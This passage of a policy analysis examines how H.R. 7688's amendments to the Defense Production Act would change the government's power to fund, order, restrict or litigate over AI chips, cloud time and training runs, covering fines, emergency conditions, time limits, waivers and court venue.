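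| Maximum fine rises from $10,000 to $100,000 | Still only about ten minutes of OpenAI's cloud contract with Amazon |
| Large section 303 projects need notice to Congress above $100 million, but no act of Congress | Easier to fund a secure chip or a transformer factory |
| The president can no longer waive the section 303 findings | Harder to subsidize ordinary accelerators |
| DPA Fund may carry over $2 billion, up from $750 million | More time to plan a factory, if Congress provides the money |
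| Government stakes must stay below 15 percent of a company | Limits investments in small suppliers more than in frontier developers |
| Surveys must be necessary and may not collect sensitive personal data | Questions about chips stay easy; questions about individual users do not |
| Officials no longer have to consult antitrust agencies at least ten days before starting a voluntary agreement | Developers could begin talks on security or pacing sooner |

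The bill's emergency requirement would probably not affect routine rated orders or a directive to a single cloud company, because the bill puts it in section 101(b). The Congressional Research Service, however, reads both the new requirement and the present limit in that section as conditions on any use of Title I's priority powers. On that reading, the Pentagon could not rate an ordinary server order unless it was responding to a declared emergency. Congress should make clear which reading it intends, because the difference affects hundreds of thousands of orders a year.

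Even the broad reading might not restrain a determined president much, because he can declare a national emergency himself. President Obama declared one over foreign cyberattacks in 2015, and later presidents renewed it. The government could rely on that declaration to get accelerators for defending hospitals from foreign hackers. It would probably need a new declaration to order an American developer to stop a training run, and would have to show that the order addressed the new emergency.

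The one-year limit applies to the same kind of control. Commerce could restrict accelerator sales for one year, or up to about 18 months if the president personally told Congress that the extension was essential. That is long enough for utilities to fix a specific weakness in their software but too short for a lasting restriction on AI development. The time limit covers only materials, so it might not apply to control over cloud time. The bill also does not clearly stop a president from ending one order and starting another.

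Other parts of the bill would give the government more freedom. Agencies could waive "relevant regulations" to buy critical technologies faster. The bill uses the definition of critical technologies in the law on foreign investment, which includes many export-controlled products. Advanced accelerators would therefore probably qualify, but it is less certain that a finished model would. Commerce might use a waiver to shorten the time a supplier has to answer an order, or to ignore a company's claim that it makes chips only for itself.

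The president could also waive rules to speed up permits for infrastructure that produces critical technologies. A chip factory would qualify, but a data center only uses chips, so its owner would have to argue that a model trained there is itself a critical technology. The bill would let the president waive regulations, but it does not expressly override state or local zoning.

H.R. 7688 would make Title III funding easier to get for projects that meet the required findings and harder for others. Today, the government would need an act of Congress or a presidential waiver to spend $80 million on processors that monitor how accelerators are used. Under the bill, an agency could proceed once the responsible official had made the findings and notified Congress of the shortfall. A plan to subsidize Nvidia's ordinary chips would not meet the required findings, and nobody could waive them.

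The bill would also send every lawsuit over the Act to the D.C. Circuit. A developer in San Francisco could no longer sue before a local federal judge, as Anthropic did when it won in California, and would have to use the court where Anthropic lost. Because appeals courts do not usually hear witnesses, a company would also find it harder to prove that officials had a hidden motive. However, companies would get a ruling sooner and would not face conflicting rulings around the country.

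The bill would end the Act's exemption from ordinary notice-and-comment law. Commerce would find it harder to rewrite its allocation rules quickly, although the waiver for critical technologies might let it avoid some of those rules altogether.

Warren Davidson, the Ohio Republican who sponsored H.R. 7688, also tried to add its text to the fiscal 2027 defense policy bill in June. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) contains the same emergency condition and limit of one year plus 180 days. It is unclear whether the House voted on the amendment, or whether the text that negotiators are finishing includes any of it. If they leave it out and Congress passes only a short extension, the present powers will continue unchanged into 2027.
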